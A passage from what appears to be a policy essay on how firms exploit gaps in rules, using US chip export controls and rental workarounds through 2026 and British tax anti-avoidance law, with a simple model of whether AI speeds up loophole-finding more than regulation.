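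US officials paid more attention to chip rentals in 2026. In June two members of Congress proposed letting cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). By August, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, the Commerce Department was studying how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). Chinese companies expected a crackdown and rushed to secure more computing capacity, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026).

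On 16 November the department announced a rule covering remote access, and it took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Existing users have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or lose access.

| Way around the licence | First significant use | Rule that covered it | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800, with slower data exchange | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
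| H20, with less processing power | February 2024 | April 2025 | 14 months |
| Renting restricted chips | March 2023 | November 2026 | 44 months |

Nvidia took about one month to offer the A800 and less than four to offer the H20, much faster than the regulators each time. It had probably started some of the design work before the rules appeared.

The A800 kept all the A100's processing power, while the H20 had only about 15% of the processing power of Nvidia's leading H100, so the 2023 rule had partly worked. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which made it better for running models than its score suggested.

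Sales still required approval, but the purpose of the requirement became less clear. In August 2025 the government agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the government's measure. Partnoy's point applies here because political decisions had opened and closed the gap while demand for the chips remained.

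The latest rule may not end the cycle. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. The firm expects that Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them on computers abroad. Because the rule targets large blocks of computing power, companies also have a reason to try splitting one large rental into several small ones.

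### Who gains speed from AI

AI could help companies find such gaps and help regulators close them. If companies find n gaps a year and each stays open for T years, the average number of open gaps is n × T. If they find 10 a year and regulators take two years to close each one, an average of 20 are open at a time. If AI then triples the rate of discovery and halves the time regulators take, the average rises to 30. To keep it at 20, regulators would have to close each gap three times as fast as before.

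Regulators have advantages. They write the rules and decide when to publish them, so they can use AI to search a draft for gaps before anyone else sees it. They can require companies to hold licences and keep records, which makes unusual conduct easier to notice. They can also use a broad standard, such as a ban on arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid a licence, to cover workarounds that nobody has thought of yet. Under the order of June 2026, the American government may get new models up to 30 days before other users, though that is short compared with the years it takes to write a law.

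Companies can adopt new tools sooner than regulators because they have fewer procedures to follow. They can read the rules, but officials often cannot see what companies are doing. Regulators have to close every gap, because a company needs only one. By the time a rule takes effect, companies may be searching it for gaps with better models than officials had when they wrote it. In the SocioHack simulation, repeated patching made loopholes less profitable but did not stop the model from finding more.

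AI will probably speed up companies more than regulators at first, especially where companies can use a workaround as soon as they find it. A tax scheme may need only a few contracts, while a new chip still has to be designed and manufactured. How much regulators gain depends on what has been delaying them. AI can shorten the time they need to notice a gap and draft a rule, but it cannot make politicians agree to close it. The Commerce Department had publicly recognised the rental problem three years before it acted, so officials would have learned little from a better search, as with the bank conduits.

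Giving an agency power to act without a new law may therefore help more than giving it better software. The November chip rule was an interim final rule, which can take effect before officials consider public comments. This saves months, but companies have less chance to point out mistakes before they have to comply.

### The cost of broad rules

Broad standards reduce the need to predict every workaround, but someone still has to apply them to each case. In August 2012 HMRC had 41,000 open avoidance cases involving individuals and smaller companies, although it had won 51 of the 60 judgments in cases where litigation began after April 2010. If AI let many more people devise their own schemes, courts might need years to hear all the resulting cases, even if most were hopeless.

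Judges also differ in how far they will depart from a law's wording. British courts have increasingly considered the purpose of tax law since 1981, but in the 2011 case *Mayes*, a judge reluctantly let taxpayers keep benefits "that Parliament cannot possibly have intended", as the National Audit Office recounts.

A broad ban on tax-driven arrangements mainly harms people who are trying to comply. Suppose a married man has used up his tax-free allowance for capital gains, so he gives shares to his wife, who sells them and uses her own allowance. Saving tax is one of his main aims, so the ban might cover the gift. Devereux and colleagues use a similar example to explain why Britain's disclosure rules need a second, narrower test, because Parliament deliberately allows such gifts.

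Uncertainty about how courts will apply a broad rule can also stop useful business. A lawful project might earn a company $1 million, but if there is a 10% chance that a court will misapply the rule and cost the company $15 million, the expected loss is $1.5 million. That exceeds the gain, so the company would abandon the project even though the law was not meant to prevent it.

For this reason, an independent review in 2011 advised Britain against a broad anti-avoidance rule and recommended a narrow one against abusive schemes. In 2013 Parliament adopted a narrow rule that covers only arrangements nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable way to act. This protects ordinary taxpayers, but it leaves HMRC to challenge less extreme schemes under other laws.

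AI might make broad standards easier to predict by estimating how a judge would rule. But if those estimates were reliable and public, companies could search them for gaps, as they do with written rules. Officials could instead review doubtful plans in advance and give binding answers. Companies would then have to wait for those answers, and the broad standard would become another approval regime.
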